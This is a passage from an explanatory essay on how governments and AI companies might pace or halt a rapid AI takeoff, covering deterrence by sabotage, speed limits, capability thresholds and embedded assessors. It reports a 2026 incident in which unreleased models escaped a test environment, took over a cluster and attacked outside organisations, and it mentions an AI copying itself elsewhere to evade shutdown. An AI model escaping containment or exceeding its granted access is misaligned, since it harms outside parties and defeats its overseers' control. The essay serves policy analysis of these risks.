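Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about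 11%. Even unreliable verification could make each country that confident that the other is holding back.

This result depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning alone. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence might set that value at 9, and would then need to be more than 50% sure that the other country would cooperate. If it set the value at 11, no amount of trust would be enough. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about how dangerous winning would be.

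Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic about verification. They expected a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see, though they conceded in a footnote that better algorithms could make such projects harder to detect. A software intelligence explosion is an extreme case, because it could take place entirely in existing buildings. They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from commercial AI, but in 2026 the companies use the same general models for customers and for research.

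### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

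A rival could escalate in steps, starting by spying on the project and then perhaps secretly corrupting its training runs. If that wasn't enough, it could openly attack the data centres' computers or power supply, and eventually bomb the buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states could already threaten such sabotage. They wanted governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

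The nuclear comparison is misleading about timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because some of its weapons would survive. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI is powerful enough to prevent it, so the saboteur needs to know when to act, but progress in software is hard to see from outside. If capability doubles every 30 days and a spy agency's information is 60 days old, the project is already four times as capable as the agency thinks.

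Governments would also find it hard to decide what should trigger an attack. AI has been gradually taking over more of the research, and there may be no particular day when ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. If governments act on weak signs, they will sometimes attack by mistake. If an agency assesses five projects every month and each assessment has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 70%. Waiting for clearer signs reduces the risk of a mistaken attack but may leave no time to act.

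An attack could start a war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might still take the risk if it expected the fighting to stay limited. A small cyberattack is less likely to provoke a war, but it may delay the project by only a few weeks. The developers can restart from a saved copy, move the work elsewhere and improve their defences, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking.

The threat of sabotage is most credible against a project that takes years and depends on new data centres. It is much less credible against a rapid software takeoff, which most needs deterring. Chan and colleagues do not endorse sabotage, but they recommend that governments clarify how deterrence would apply to an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates by surprise.

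### The 2026 campaign for pacing

In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cite the incident as an example of developers already struggling to control new models.

At the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such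 research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The signatures on the statement suggest something closer to a trust dilemma, because people who wanted to race whatever others did would have no use for a way to stop together. According to Clark's *Import AI 467*, the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But signing required little of them, and the statement set no conditions under which they would have to slow down.

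A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI would probably move faster than governments.

In recommendations published later that month, Chan and colleagues called on governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is progressing and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also wanted governments to be able to limit the speed of progress and shut down dangerous experiments, and companies to carry out automated research on isolated networks. Governments should also develop methods for verifying international agreements before they need them. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Chan and colleagues stress that an intelligence explosion is far from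 certain, but warn that "the window for action may close" once one begins.

### Speed limits

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible limits on self-improvement, such as a maximum gain in capability per month or a compulsory pause at certain levels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 30 November that a company that develops a much more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared this delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

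The comparison is a good one because a waiting period would impose a minimum generation time, which Ord showed rules out an asymptote. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has voluntarily started a 14-day wait. That would allow up to 26 generations a year.

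A waiting period does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last. If each of four generations in a year were ten times as capable as the one before, the total gain would still be 10,000-fold. Amodei therefore also wants the law to bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety measures have improved enough.

If everyone had to slow down, a single winner would become less likely, because a lead of the same length gives a smaller advantage when progress is slower. Rivals and governments would also have more time to respond.

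A company that slows down alone mainly loses its lead. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies.

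Amodei wants to combine slower development at home with stricter controls on China's access to chips, data centres and American AI. Fist and Khan likewise recommend extending the American lead, while moving people and computing power from risky automated research to safety work and useful applications. One of their readers objected that extending the lead seems to require the acceleration that slower development is meant to limit. The two aims are compatible if the United States extends its lead by slowing China down instead of speeding up its own development. But China would have little reason to join an agreement that kept it permanently behind.

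### Agreed limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Passing the first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training and testing its most capable models in September, without knowing whether competitors followed similar standards.

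Altman and Brockman rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limits they proposed would make that outcome less likely, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited.

The companies would need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a text has N pieces and the model gave the correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

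perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

The measure has serious weaknesses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that companies' figures are hard to compare. One reason they are hard to compare is that companies can divide the same text into pieces of different lengths. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

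Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its AI became much better at research.

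### Outside assessors inside the companies

Independent observers could tell governments and competitors whether a company was keeping to an agreement. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

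Such assessors could notice a takeoff much sooner than a foreign spy agency. But they have no power to stop one, and companies can limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did with METR's separate report on acceleration. Publishing delays also matter more as progress speeds up. If the assessors could report serious concerns to a government immediately, commercial secrecy would be less of an obstacle.

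### Opposition from both sides

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS News in September that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can but not release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown, Says US Must Move*). A few weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia earns more when AI developers buy more chips. Releasing only safe products would not prevent a takeoff inside a company, because the dangerous model might never be released.

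President Trump has argued that slowing down would help China, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reported. Trump's objection is reasonable if only American companies slow down. If each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days and Chinese companies lost no time, a nine-month lead would disappear after three generations. But Chinese developers copy a good deal from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too.

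Others think pacing does not go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example, because this encourages competitors to race too. He argued that a company could set the same example from second place.

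### What is in force

Most of the stronger measures are still proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a leading project |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
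| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | Lets outsiders examine the company but not stop it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay | Voluntary | Slows one company slightly |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | Would slow each cycle of self-improvement |
| Common capability limits | Proposed by OpenAI | Could let rivals catch up, but has no agreed measure or enforcement |
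| Power to halt dangerous research | Recommended by Chan and colleagues | Could stop a takeoff if used in time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | Would outlaw the project |
| Sabotage of a project seeking dominance | Proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Could delay it, but might start a war |

Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The bills would help keep China behind but would not stop one American company from pulling ahead of the others.

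### Whether anyone could act in time

If governments start legislating only once a hard takeoff is under way, they will be too late. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 18 months before it takes effect, and a hard takeoff would be over well within that time. Even a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is long if capability doubles every week.

If a takeoff lasted only hours or days, people would have almost no chance to discuss it, and only automatic safeguards would help. For example, a data centre's systems could block an experiment that lacked permission from someone outside the project. A takeoff of several months would give people a better chance to intervene, provided that assessors were already inside the company and a government already had the legal power to act on their warnings.

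Shutting down the computers would be the easiest part of stopping a project. Ownership of AI hardware is so concentrated that the American government could stop most projects by giving orders to a few data-centre owners. But it would have to act before the AI could copy itself elsewhere or the project gained enough influence to block the order. Officials would also have to be willing to give up some of their country's lead in AI based on uncertain evidence.

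The American government might decide to take over the leading project. American competitors could not easily resist this, and the takeover would put more of the world's chips under one authority. Foreign governments would then have to choose between negotiating with the United States and trying to sabotage its project. There is no agreed way to verify a pause yet, so negotiators would have to design one while the AI was still improving.
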